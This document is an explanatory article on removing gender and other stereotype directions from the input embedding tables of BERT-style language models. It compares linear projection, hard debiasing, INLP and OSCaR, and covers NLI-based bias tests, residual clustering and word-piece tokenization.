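# Debiasing the input embedding layer of transformer language models, and whether fine-tuning undoes it

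## What is the input embedding layer, and what does debiasing it mean?

A transformer language model is a neural network that represents text as vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. Its first component, the input embedding layer, is a table that gives each unit of the model's vocabulary one fixed vector. Debiasing this layer means changing its vectors, but not the later layers, so that the vectors no longer carry a particular social stereotype, usually the association of an occupation with one gender.

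Debiasing dates from a time when developers built language systems on top of standalone tables of word vectors. Around 2019, researchers began applying it to models with many layers. Most of the direct evidence concerns BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, and its close relative RoBERTa. Both are small by current standards, and people use them to classify text rather than to write it.

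### One sentence on its way through BERT

Before a model processes the sentence "The nurse ate a bagel", software splits it into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, some of them whole words and others pieces of words. For now, this example treats each of the five words as one token. Every token has an index number, and the model receives only these numbers.

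The table is a matrix, E, with one row per token. In the base version of BERT, each row has 768 numbers, so E holds about 23 million of the model's 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model takes the index of "nurse" and copies the corresponding row. The textbook chapter *Transformers* also describes this lookup as multiplying a vector by E, where the vector has a 1 at the token's index and zeros everywhere else. The product is the same row. So far, the other words in the sentence, such as "ate" and "bagel", have not affected the result.

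Word order is still missing, and the model supplies it by adding a second vector that stands for the position. BERT adds a third one, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second sentence of a pair. Because BERT also places a special marker before the text, "nurse" comes third, and its input is

E[nurse] + P[3] + S[first sentence]

where P is a table of position vectors and S a table with one vector for each sentence of the pair. This sum changes if "nurse" moves to another place in the sentence. It does not change if other words replace its neighbours.

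The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step takes each token in turn, weights all the tokens in the text, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to that token's vector. A feedforward step then transforms each vector separately, so information from other tokens enters only through attention. After one layer, the vector for "nurse" already depends on "ate" and "bagel". The vector a layer computes for a token in a particular sentence is called a contextual representation. The token's row in E is called a static embedding because it is the same in every sentence.

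The word "nurse" shows the difference. It is a noun in the example and a verb in "to nurse a grudge", but both uses share one row of E. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how far later layers move away from such a fixed vector. It compared the vectors that BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (an older model that uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer) computed for the same word in different sentences. These vectors became less alike in higher layers. After a correction for the tendency of all vectors in these models to point in similar directions, even the best single vector for a word accounted, on average, for less than 5% of the variance in its contextual representations.

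### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the inference task

BERT gets its parameters in two stages. In the first, pretraining, its developers took about 3.3 billion words of text from books and English Wikipedia, hid some of the tokens, and trained the model to guess them. The model had to guess 15% of the tokens. It learns the rows of E at this stage, along with its other parameters, and stereotypes in the text can enter those rows.

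Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues put a small classifier on top of the pretrained model and then adjusted all the parameters together, including E. Anyone starting from the same pretrained model could repeat their results in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, describe training that instead freezes the pretrained parameters or changes only the last few layers. An edit to E remains unchanged if E is frozen, but the original BERT method can change every row again.

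Most of the studies use natural language inference (NLI), a task in which the model reads a premise sentence and a hypothesis sentence and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The premise "The nurse ate a bagel" entails "The nurse ate something" and contradicts "Nobody ate anything". The correct label is neutral if the hypothesis is "The woman ate a bagel", since the nurse may or may not be a woman.

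Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, turned that last kind of pair into a test for bias. They made premises by filling the template "The subject verb a/an object" with 164 occupations, 27 verbs and 184 objects. For each hypothesis, they replaced the occupation with a gendered word such as "man" or "lady". This gave more than two million pairs, all of which should be labelled "neutral". A model's neutrality score is either the average probability it gives to "neutral" or the share of pairs for which "neutral" is its most probable label. An unbiased model would score 1 on both.

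BERT, after ordinary fine-tuning on a standard NLI dataset, scored 0.421 and 0.397. The same model labelled about 90% of ordinary test pairs correctly, so a general weakness at inference cannot explain the result. In one extreme error, a model that used GloVe, a popular set of static word vectors, assigned a 98% probability that "The nurse can afford a wagon" entails "The lady can afford a wagon". The sentences are odd, but equally so whichever gendered word the hypothesis contains.

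### What counts as bias, and whom it can hurt

"Bias" has many meanings in machine learning. Here it means unwanted stereotypical associations in a model's representations, as in *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020). The word "unwanted" matters because many associations with gender are correct. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) separates gender-specific words, such as "brother" or "businesswoman", from gender-neutral ones, such as "nurse". The vector for "brother" should be closer to "man" than to "woman". The vector for "nurse" may be fairly close to both, since nurses, men and women are all human beings, but a difference between the two distances suggests bias.

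The neutrality score is less specific than this definition, because a departure from "neutral" in any direction lowers it. In one example from *OSCaR*, a GloVe model assigned a probability of 84% to the inference that a doctor who bought a bagel was a woman, the reverse of the usual stereotype. The inference is still invalid, and it depends only on an occupation and a gendered word.

Researchers care about gender bias in word vectors because systems that rank or classify documents use these vectors as input, so the bias can unfairly affect who gets jobs or attention. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a search engine that looks for computer science students at a university. Two students' web pages are identical except for the names, John and Mary. Computing terms lie closer to male names than to female ones in the word vectors, so the engine ranks John's page higher. A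 classifier that screens job applications could go wrong in the same way. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) counts such a classifier as unfair if it wrongly rejects a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. Neither example describes a system in use.

This work treats gender as either male or female. In *OSCaR*, Dev and colleagues acknowledge that gender is not limited to these two. They note that English pronouns reinforce the binary and that other genders are either missing from the vectors or poorly represented, so any estimate of their association with occupations would be unreliable. They also name omission as a possible harm in itself. Because the test sentences also leave out non-binary people, a model could get a perfect neutrality score on "man" and "woman" and still handle text about non-binary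 people badly.

### How debiasing moved from word vectors to the first layer

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with word vectors of 300 numbers each, which the word2vec program had learned from Google News articles. They ranked occupations along the line from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist came out at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protege at the male end. Simply counting phrases would have been misleading, because writers tend to leave common assumptions unstated, and "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse". The vectors still placed "nurse" nearer to "female", because they reflect the wider range of words that appear around a word.

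Their remedy had two conflicting aims. They wanted gender-neutral words to be equally far from "he" and "she", but they also wanted to keep "father" close to "man" and the vectors useful for other purposes. They estimated a gender direction from pairs of gendered words, then subtracted from each gender-neutral word's vector its component along that direction, an operation called linear projection. They also saw that relations between neutral words can reflect gender indirectly. For example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations.

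The debiasing procedure needs one vector per word, but the upper layers of BERT give a word such as "nurse" a different vector in each sentence that contains it. *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) lists further obstacles. The large version of BERT has 340 million parameters with complicated relations among them, so it is hard to tell which are responsible for a given word's bias. The same word may also show bias in one context and none in another.

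One workaround is to average a word's vectors into a single vector. In a 2019 paper, Dev and colleagues tried this with ELMo by running a million sentences through the model and averaging each word's vectors at each of the model's three layers. They found a clear gender direction in the averages and removed it from every layer. The direction was a good one judging by the geometry of the vectors, but removing it had little effect on the inference test. On three of the four measures, it raised neutrality less than removing a random direction did. They suspected that removing a random direction damages the model's structure, and that the model then defaults to predicting "neutral".

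That left the first layer. Dev and colleagues describe ELMo's first layer as essentially a look-up table for words, independent of context, and BERT's table E is the same kind of object for tokens. The familiar method works on this table without averaging. "He" and "she" are each a single token in BERT, so the difference between their rows gives a gender direction. All the text the model processes also passes through the table, so an edit there limits the information that the inner layers receive. The edit is a small calculation on an existing model, whereas pretraining a new one on more balanced text is slow and expensive. These reasons for choosing the first layer were largely practical, and nobody had shown that the bias was concentrated there.

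### Reaching the predictions and surviving fine-tuning

The edit's usefulness depends on whether changing the table affects the model's predictions and whether the change remains after fine-tuning.

Reaching the predictions is a matter of measurement as well as mechanism. An intrinsic measure looks for bias in the vectors or in the pretrained model. The commonest for word vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test, which starts from a word w and two lists, say A of male words and B of female words, and computes

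s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where a runs over A, b runs over B, and cos is the cosine similarity, a number that is higher the more nearly two vectors point the same way. The test adds up these differences for two contrasting sets of words, such as career words and family words, and compares the totals. An extrinsic measure looks at the output of a system that someone has trained for a task. The share of qualified women whom a hiring classifier rejects is one, and so is the neutrality score.

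Projection lowers intrinsic measures almost by construction, since it removes the component they measure, but extrinsic measures may not fall with them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made static vectors more or less biased in steps, trained hundreds of models on them, and recorded both kinds of measure. They tested hate speech detection and coreference resolution (deciding which person a pronoun refers to) in English and Spanish. The two kinds of measure rose and fell together in a handful of conditions, but in most there was no correlation or a negative one.

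Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the earlier comparison had often paired measures of different biases. When they used the same characteristic words for both intrinsic and extrinsic measures, they found moderate to high correlations with some extrinsic measures and little or none with the rest. Both studies concern static vectors, with no transformer layers between the embedding table and the decision. In a model with twelve such layers, a table that measures as unbiased is even weaker evidence of unbiased predictions, and only testing the predictions can show whether they are biased.

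Whether debiasing survives fine-tuning depends on whether the developer edits the embedding table once or keeps applying the projection. In *OSCaR*, Dev and colleagues edited RoBERTa's table once, debiasing its rows before fine-tuning and then letting training change them freely. In the 2019 experiments with BERT, the version that worked applied the projection during fine-tuning and again at test time. When the projection is maintained in this way, the vectors that leave the table have no component along the chosen direction, however training changes the rows. A one-time edit does not guarantee this, so good results with a maintained projection do not show that a one-time edit would last.

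## How is the embedding matrix edited?

In *OSCaR*, Dev and colleagues compared four ways to edit the table E: linear projection, hard debiasing, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and their own rotation method, also named OSCaR. All four take the table and some word lists and return a table of the same size. Researchers designed them for static word vectors, so most of the evidence on how they compare comes from GloVe.

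### Finding the gender direction

Each method needs at least one estimate of the gender direction, v. The simplest is the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", scaled to length 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues favoured this pair because both words are frequent and have few other meanings, whereas "man" can also refer to humankind. They asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and for words with a stereotypical gender, such as "sewing". Assigning each word to "she" or "he", whichever vector was closer, matched the crowd workers' judgments on 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. A single direction therefore contains both kinds of association, so a method that deletes it removes definitional gender along with the stereotypes.

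Other word pairs give slightly different directions. For instance, "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", but "grandmother" is not. To reduce the effect of such quirks, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences within ten pairs and computed their first principal component, the direction that accounts for the most variation among them. Two other methods don't use pairs. One subtracts the average vector of a list of female names from the average for male names. The other trains a linear classifier to separate male from female words and uses the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

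These estimates agree fairly well. Dev and colleagues reported in 2019 that in GloVe, "he" minus "she" has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with a direction from names and 0.76 with one from gendered word pairs. In *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment*, Dev (2020) found a similar value, 0.809, between a names direction and a word-pair direction. These values are high, since two random directions in 300 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. But deleting "he" minus "she" still removes only part of what separates male names from female names. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.80, removing the direction of one from the other leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.80²) = 0.6.

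The method used to estimate v also affects the results. Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *VERB*, estimated v from names in several ways, projected each estimate out of GloVe and ran the inference test. The neutrality score rose from 0.297 before any edit to 0.346 with the principal component of the names, 0.379 with the difference of averages, 0.383 with the classifier's direction and 0.386 with an iterative search for the best direction.

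Biases without a natural pair of opposites are harder to locate. For nationality, Dev and colleagues' 2019 paper used the first principal component of the embeddings of eight words such as "French". The cosine similarity between this direction and the one from the full list of nationalities was only 0.56, compared with 0.72 for religion.

### Linear projection

Linear projection subtracts from a vector w its component along v:

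w′ = w − (w·v)v

The dot product w·v measures how far w extends along v. Applied to every row of the table at once, the operation is

E′ = E(I − vvᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. In BERT the rows still have 768 coordinates, but they now lie in a space of 767 dimensions. Repeating the operation changes nothing.

In a made-up three-dimensional example, "he" is (3, 5, 1) and "she" is (0, 1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

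| Word | w | w·v | w′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, −2, 2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2, 2) |
| engineer | (2, 1, 2) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 2) |
| he | (3, 5, 1) | 5.8 | (−0.48, 0.36, 1) |
| she | (0, 1, 1) | 0.8 | (−0.48, 0.36, 1) |

"Nurse" began on the female side of v and "engineer" on the male side. Both now have a component of zero along v, but their third coordinates, where v is zero, are unchanged, and the two occupations remain distinct. "He" and "she" have become the same vector. This would happen with any numbers when v is computed from the difference between those two words, because removing the component along v then removes their entire difference. A model that uses this table cannot distinguish the two pronouns unless further training separates their rows again.

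The formula printed in *OSCaR*, w′ = w − w(w·v), contains a slip. It multiplies w by a number instead of subtracting w's component along v. In the example, it would turn "nurse" into (2, −4, 4), which is twice as long as the original vector and points in the same direction. Dev gives the correct formula.

In 2019 experiments by Dev and colleagues, projecting the "he" minus "she" direction out of GloVe embeddings raised the average probability of "neutral" from 0.387 to 0.480. When they instead removed eight random directions, one at a time, the average probability fell slightly, to 0.362, so the gain came from removing the "he" minus "she" direction in particular.

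### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing is the original method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and it treats different words differently. It needs a list of words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" or "king". Since nobody can list every such word, they trained a linear classifier on a starting list and used it to sort the rest of the vocabulary. The words it labels as gendered keep their vectors. The other words go through a step named neutralise, which is linear projection followed by rescaling to length 1:

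w′ = (w − (w·v)v) / ‖w − (w·v)v‖

A further step, equalise, applies to listed pairs such as "man" and "woman". Let μ be the average of the two vectors and let ν = μ − (μ·v)v be that average without its gender component. The new vectors are

ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) v and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) v

The square root gives both vectors a length of 1. Suppose v is (1, 0), "man" is (0.6, 0.8) and "woman" is (−0.8, 0.6). Then μ is (−0.1, 0.7), ν is (0, 0.7), and the equalised vectors are about (0.71, 0.7) and (−0.71, 0.7). They differ only along the gender direction. A neutralised word such as "nurse", at (0, 1), has a dot product of 0.7 with each, so it is equally close to both. (*OSCaR* describes the equalised pair as lying entirely outside the gender direction, the opposite of what the original formula does.)

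This keeps "man" and "woman" apart, which plain projection does not guarantee. But equalising erases every other difference between the members of a pair, so a language model could no longer use the vectors to prefer "to grandfather a regulation" over "to grandmother a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer variant with a setting that balances bias removal against similarity to the original vectors.

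### Iterative nullspace projection

INLP removes several directions from the embeddings, on the suspicion that gender does not lie along just one. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, labelled a large set of words as male-biased, female-biased or neutral, according to their position between "he" and "she", and trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from the word vectors. With two classes, a linear classifier decides from the dot product of the word vector with a weight vector u, so projecting out u makes that classifier useless. A new classifier, trained on the projected vectors, may still predict gender from another direction. The method projects out that direction too, and repeats until classifiers do no better than guessing the most common label.

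Each new classifier is trained only on what the earlier projections have left, so the directions it finds are perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The whole sequence is therefore equivalent to a single matrix that removes all these directions at once. With two classes, each round removes at most one dimension, so 35 rounds leave at least 265 of GloVe's 300 dimensions, or 733 of the 768 in BERT's embedding table.

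Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of the procedure on GloVe, with 7,500 words in each of the three classes. A linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy beforehand and 49.3% afterward, which is about chance. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% afterward. The method guarantees only that a linear classifier will fail, a property Ravfogel and colleagues call linear guarding.

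According to *Shielded Representations* (2023), every round of removal shortens the vectors, and enough rounds would reduce them to zero. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, questioned whether so many rounds were necessary. Instead of using an ordinary linear classifier, which depends mostly on the words nearest its boundary, they used the difference between the average male and average female vectors, which takes all the words into account. For two classes, one projection along that direction achieved linear guarding, whereas they found that INLP needed 10 to 15. The single projection also disturbed the words' neighbourhoods less.

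The version of INLP in *OSCaR* differs slightly from the original. It first projects out "he" minus "she" from all words except those on a list of about 1,400 gendered terms. It then trains classifiers for 35 rounds on the words that had been most extreme along that direction.

### OSCaR

OSCaR (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification) aims to make gender and occupation independent without removing the direction that represents either one. It rotates one direction until it is perpendicular to the other.

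The method needs two unit vectors, a gender direction g and an occupation direction o. Dev and colleagues took g from "he" and "she", and o from the first principal component of ten occupations, including "scientist", "nurse" and "banker". In their definition of the method, gender stays fixed and occupation rotates, but their description of the experiments swaps the two, so it is uncertain which direction stayed fixed in practice. This account keeps gender fixed, as Rathore and colleagues do.

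The directions g and o span a plane. The method finds the unit vector o′ in that plane that is perpendicular to g:

o′ = (o − (o·g)g) / ‖o − (o·g)g‖

Every word vector x then has two coordinates in the plane, x·g and x·o′. OSCaR changes only these two, so the other 298 dimensions of a GloVe vector stay the same.

Within the plane, different words rotate by different amounts. Let α be the angle between g and o, and let θ = 90° − α be the turn that would make o perpendicular to g. For a word at an angle φ from g, on the same side of g as o, the turn is

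- θ × φ/α, if φ is at most α
- θ × (180° − φ)/(180° − α), if φ is larger than α

A word on the other side of g from o turns by the same angle as the vector pointing in the opposite direction. If α is 60°, then θ is 30°. A word lying along o turns by the full 30°, to 90°. A word at 30°, halfway between gender and occupation, turns by 15°, to 45°. A word at 120° also turns by 15°, to 135°. A word lying along g does not move.

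The rule stretches some angles and squeezes others, but different angles stay different, so someone who knew g and o could reverse the edit exactly, which is impossible after a projection. This reversibility is why OSCaR preserves so much information, but it also means that only the occupation direction as a whole becomes perpendicular to gender. A particular occupation may still lean towards "he" or "she", as the word that ended at 45° does. Haghighatkhah and colleagues add that the method leaves gender associations with anything other than the chosen attribute largely in place.

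### What the edits did to GloVe

Dev and colleagues tested whether each edit removed stereotypes and whether it kept valid information about gender. For stereotypes they used the neutrality score and the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). With s(w, A, B) again measuring how much closer w is to the words in A than to those in B, the WEAT effect size for two sets of words, X and Y, is

[mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

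A score of 0 means no difference in association. *OSCaR* prints the formula with sums instead of means. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) explains that the statistic for testing significance uses sums, while the effect size uses means. With means and sets of equal size, the score cannot exceed 2. All the scores in *OSCaR* are below 2, so they are probably effect sizes. The same formula is still used in a software package for measuring bias, described in *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025).

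Dev and colleagues introduced two tests to measure what the edits preserved. One of them, WEAT*, uses the WEAT formula with sets A and B that are legitimately male and female, so a high score means the edit kept valid gender information. One version of WEAT* uses 59 gendered words for each sex, such as "uncle" and "aunt", and another uses 700 names for each.

The Sentence Inference Retention Test (SIRT) is a counterpart to the neutrality test. It has about 47,000 sentence pairs that should be labelled "entailment", such as "The lady bought a bagel" and "The woman bought a bagel". In about as many other pairs, "man" replaces "woman" and the correct label is "contradiction". This label assumes that both sentences describe the same event, since otherwise a lady and a man could each buy a bagel. Each SIRT score below is the average probability that the model gives to the correct label.

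| Edit to GloVe | WEAT, occupations (0 is best) | Neutrality (1 is best) | WEAT*, gendered words (high is good) | WEAT*, names (high is good) | SIRT, entailment | SIRT, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.768 | 0.321 | 1.856 | 1.874 | 0.895 | 0.840 |
| Linear projection | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.207 | 1.389 | 0.810 | 0.715 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.241 | 0.347 | 1.554 | 0.822 | 0.668 | 0.544 |
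| INLP | 0.495 | 0.499 | 1.368 | 0.873 | 0.748 | 0.624 |
| OSCaR | 0.235 | 0.400 | 1.396 | 1.543 | 0.845 | 0.747 |

The methods rank differently on WEAT and the inference test. Hard debiasing almost eliminated the WEAT association with occupations but barely raised neutrality on the inference test. INLP reduced the WEAT association less but raised neutrality much more. OSCaR came second on neutrality and kept the most information on both halves of SIRT. On RoBERTa, however, OSCaR ranked ahead of INLP on neutrality.

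INLP leads on neutrality because a model that can no longer tell male words from female ones is more likely to predict "neutral". The same loss lowers its SIRT scores. In the clearest example, the premise is that a matriarch sold a watch, and the hypothesis is that a woman did. With unedited GloVe vectors, the model gave the correct label, entailment, a probability of 97%. After a projection, that probability fell to 16%, and the probability of "neutral" rose to 62%. The neutrality score cannot distinguish a model that has lost a stereotype from one that has lost the concept of gender, so it needs to be paired with a retention test.

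Ordinary quality tests would have missed this loss. On a standard word-similarity test, GloVe scored 0.697 before editing and between 0.686 and 0.695 after each of the four edits. Accuracy on normal inference data also stayed about the same, except after hard debiasing, which lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 87.3 to 83.3.

The word lists weaken some of these comparisons. The WEAT scores for occupations are based on six words, three stereotypically male and three stereotypically female. One of them, "nurse", is also among the ten words that define OSCaR's occupation direction, although Dev and colleagues state that OSCaR's training and test words do not overlap. They acknowledge that such overlaps may favour hard debiasing and INLP. On the other two WEAT tests, which contrast work with home and mathematics with art, OSCaR scored 0.170 and 0.307, about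 the same as linear projection and worse than INLP.

A more basic problem with WEAT* is that it treats "manager", "poet", "governor" and "mayor" as male words, because its list pairs them with feminine forms such as "manageress" and "poetess". The neutrality test uses the same words as examples of gender-neutral occupations. An association between "manager" and men therefore counts as valid information in WEAT* but as bias in the neutrality test.

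WEAT is also limited as evidence that an edit has worked. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that it can confirm that a stereotype is present but cannot prove that none exists. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. WEAT scores can also improve for reasons unconnected with gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that INLP achieved lower scores than a single projection on two of three WEAT tests, but that following the single projection with projections along random directions produced the same improvement.

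Comparisons between linear projection and hard debiasing also vary with the set-up. On GloVe vectors from Wikipedia, Dev found that the two methods scored almost the same on WEAT. Hard debiasing scored 1.221 and linear projection scored 1.219 or 1.234, depending on the direction used, compared with 1.623 without any edit. Projection did clearly better, with 0.996 out of 1 against 0.917, on a test of whether occupations rank in the same order by closeness to the average male word as by closeness to the average female word. But Dev had computed the gender direction from the same word pairs that supplied those averages, so projection was almost guaranteed a score near 1.

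### Do biased words still cluster together?

Even when vectors score perfectly along the gender direction, gender information may remain elsewhere in them. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that it does. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues, excluding words that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm given no gender labels then divided the words into two groups. These groups matched the words' original bias with 99.9% accuracy before hard debiasing and 92.5% after it.

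After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "woman" than to "man", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg thought that discrimination was more likely to arise from such groupings than from a word's closeness to "he" or "she". A system that screens CVs could learn to score one cluster of words higher than the other without using any explicitly gendered word.

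The reason is visible in the algebra. If a and b are the components of two words w and u along v, then after projection

w′·u′ = w·u − ab

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that 327 occupation words in their vectors had an average absolute component of 0.08 along the gender direction. For two words with components of that size, projection changes the dot product by only 0.0064 (0.08 × 0.08). Most similarities therefore hardly change, and most words keep their neighbours. The effect is larger for some pairs. By the researchers' calculation, the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", and after debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations most associated with "softball".

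In the 2019 paper, Dev and colleagues replied that this is a defect of hard debiasing, which sorts words into categories and treats each category differently. They argued that projecting every vector cannot leave residual information among associated words. They are right about one kind of error, in which the classifier in hard debiasing wrongly labels a stereotyped word as gendered by definition, so the word keeps its whole gender component. Projecting every vector avoids this error because it doesn't depend on categories.

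The reply does not, however, explain the clusters. Gonen and Goldberg excluded the gendered words before running these tests, so hard debiasing had already projected the words in their clusters. Projecting the whole vocabulary along the same direction would give those words the same vectors, apart from their lengths. Projecting the gendered words as well makes no difference to them, because a neutral word with no component along v has the same dot product with "woman" whether or not "woman" has been projected.

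Experiments support this. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used projections along differences of class averages, with no list of exempt words. Linear classifiers then failed to recover the words' original gender bias, but a non-linear one still did so with 81.6% accuracy. Their measure of bias among a word's neighbours was 74.5%, compared with 73.4% after INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues, who include Gonen and Goldberg, say that INLP reduces many, but not all, of the problems raised in the earlier critique.

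The objection therefore applies to all three methods that use projection. It probably applies to OSCaR too, because a reversible rotation in one plane leaves the other 298 dimensions, and any clusters in them, unchanged. A transformer's layers are non-linear, like the classifiers that recovered gender in these experiments, so the geometry of the edited table does not prevent them from using the gender information that remains.

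### Word lists and differentiability

Linear projection and OSCaR are also easier to apply to a new model than hard debiasing and INLP, because they need only short word lists to define their directions and then apply the same rule to every word. Hard debiasing and INLP also need long lists of words to leave alone, equalise or train on, and these lists are never complete. For example, they protect only some names, and both methods lost far more information about names than linear projection or OSCaR did.

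| Method | Lists to define directions | Further lists | Differentiable, according to Dev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projection | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Hard debiasing | 1 | 4 | No |
| INLP | 1 | 3 | No |
| OSCaR | 2 | 0 | Almost everywhere |

An operation is differentiable if small changes in its input produce smooth changes in its output. Neural networks learn by working backwards from their errors through every operation, so a differentiable edit can remain part of the model during fine-tuning. OSCaR is differentiable except at the few angles where its rule changes. Dev and colleagues instead chose a one-time edit for RoBERTa, partly to keep the comparison fair to hard debiasing and INLP.

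The obstacle to using INLP during fine-tuning is its search for directions, which involves training one classifier after another. The search produces a fixed matrix, and multiplying by it is as differentiable as multiplying by I − vvᵀ. A developer could therefore keep the finished projection in place during fine-tuning, as long as the directions stayed the same.

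## What happens when a word is split into several tokens?

Researchers designed the four editing methods for tables in which every row stands for a word. In BERT's table, many rows stand for pieces such as "sov" or "ar". A word made of several pieces has no row of its own, so a developer can't use the word to compute a direction, or edit it without also changing other words that contain the same pieces.

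### How a vocabulary splits words

RoBERTa's vocabulary of word pieces comes from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. BERT's vocabulary comes from WordPiece, a similar procedure that scores the pairs differently. To split a new word, BERT's tokenizer finds the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the rest. Both methods usually keep common words whole and split rare ones.

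BERT splits "Kosovar" into "ko", "-sov" and "-ar", where a hyphen marks a piece that continues a word (Dev et al., 2019). *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that another transformer split "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian". Some published splits are only illustrations. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) splits "hispanic" into "his" and "panic", and a few lines later into "his", "pa" and "nic", to explain a problem with counting tokens.

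Tokenizers split rare words more often than common ones, so splitting affects some social groups more than others. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examined 5,748 first names and confirmed an earlier finding that White male names, the most frequent in training text, are the most likely to be single tokens. *Tokenization Matters* (2023) reports that byte-pair encoding also splits neopronouns such as "xe" and "ey", which some non-binary people use, far more than "he" and "she".

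### Finding the direction

Splitting causes no difficulty for the usual gender direction, which is computed from "he" and "she", because both are single tokens in BERT. In *OSCaR*, Dev and colleagues claimed that all the words on their lists of gendered words are single tokens in RoBERTa. This is more surprising for "councilwoman", "stepdaughter" and "gelding" than for "aunt" and "husband", all of which are on the lists.

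Nationality and religion are harder to debias. With GloVe, Dev and colleagues tested these biases using premises such as "The evil person crashed a car" and hypotheses such as "The French person crashed a car", combining 26 adjectives with 32 nationalities or 17 religious groups. The correct label was always "neutral". For nationality, projecting out one direction, estimated from eight other nationality words, raised the average probability of "neutral" from 0.713 to 0.808. For religion, projecting out two directions raised it from 0.710 to 0.794.

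They did not repeat either test on BERT, explaining that splitting words made the directions harder to identify and that they had no method for defining them. The paper therefore gives no BERT scores for nationality or religion, even for the unedited model. The inference test does not require each word to be a single token, though, because BERT can label a sentence pair however many tokens "Kosovar" is split into.

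Splitting is probably only part of the explanation. The eight nationality words used for GloVe were "American", "Chinese", "Egyptian", "French", "German", "Korean", "Pakistani" and "Spanish". Most of these are common words that BERT probably stores as single tokens, and "Kosovar" is on neither of the paper's nationality lists. A developer could therefore probably have computed a nationality direction from BERT's embedding table, though it may not have been a good one, because nationality has no equivalent of "he" and "she". In ELMo, where the first layer gives every word a single vector, the same kind of edit made predictions on nationality and religion less neutral.

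*From Prejudice to Parity* (2024) offers a way to define directions for more than two groups. For race, it averages the vectors of terms such as "black", "caucasian" and "asian" to get a neutral reference point, then subtracts that point from each group's vector:

bᵢ = gᵢ − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)/k

where gᵢ is the vector for group i and k is the number of groups. The resulting vectors add up to zero, so three groups give at most two independent directions. This removes the need for opposites, but each group still needs a vector, and the formula does not supply one for a term in several pieces.

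*CatRAG* (2026) later covered some of the missing biases in a different model, asking a small Llama model with a projected input embedding layer questions about nationality and race as well as gender. The system also added retrieved documents to each prompt, so its overall scores do not isolate the effect of the projection.

Splitting can also distort bias tests that compare how likely a model is to produce different words. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found, mostly in experiments on small English models, that models give a string significantly more probability when it is a single token than when it is split, and that the effect grows during training. On a fill-in-the-blank test, a model might therefore prefer "French" to "Kosovar" partly because of their token counts. The neutrality score avoids this problem because the model only reads the words and chooses among three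 labels.

### One word, several rows

A word that is never split may still have more than one row in the embedding matrix. RoBERTa and many later models attach a space to the word that follows it, so " he" in the middle of a sentence and "he" after an opening quotation mark are different tokens. Capitalized forms are different tokens too. BERT separates words at spaces first, so it has no leading-space forms, and its uncased version converts all text to lower case.

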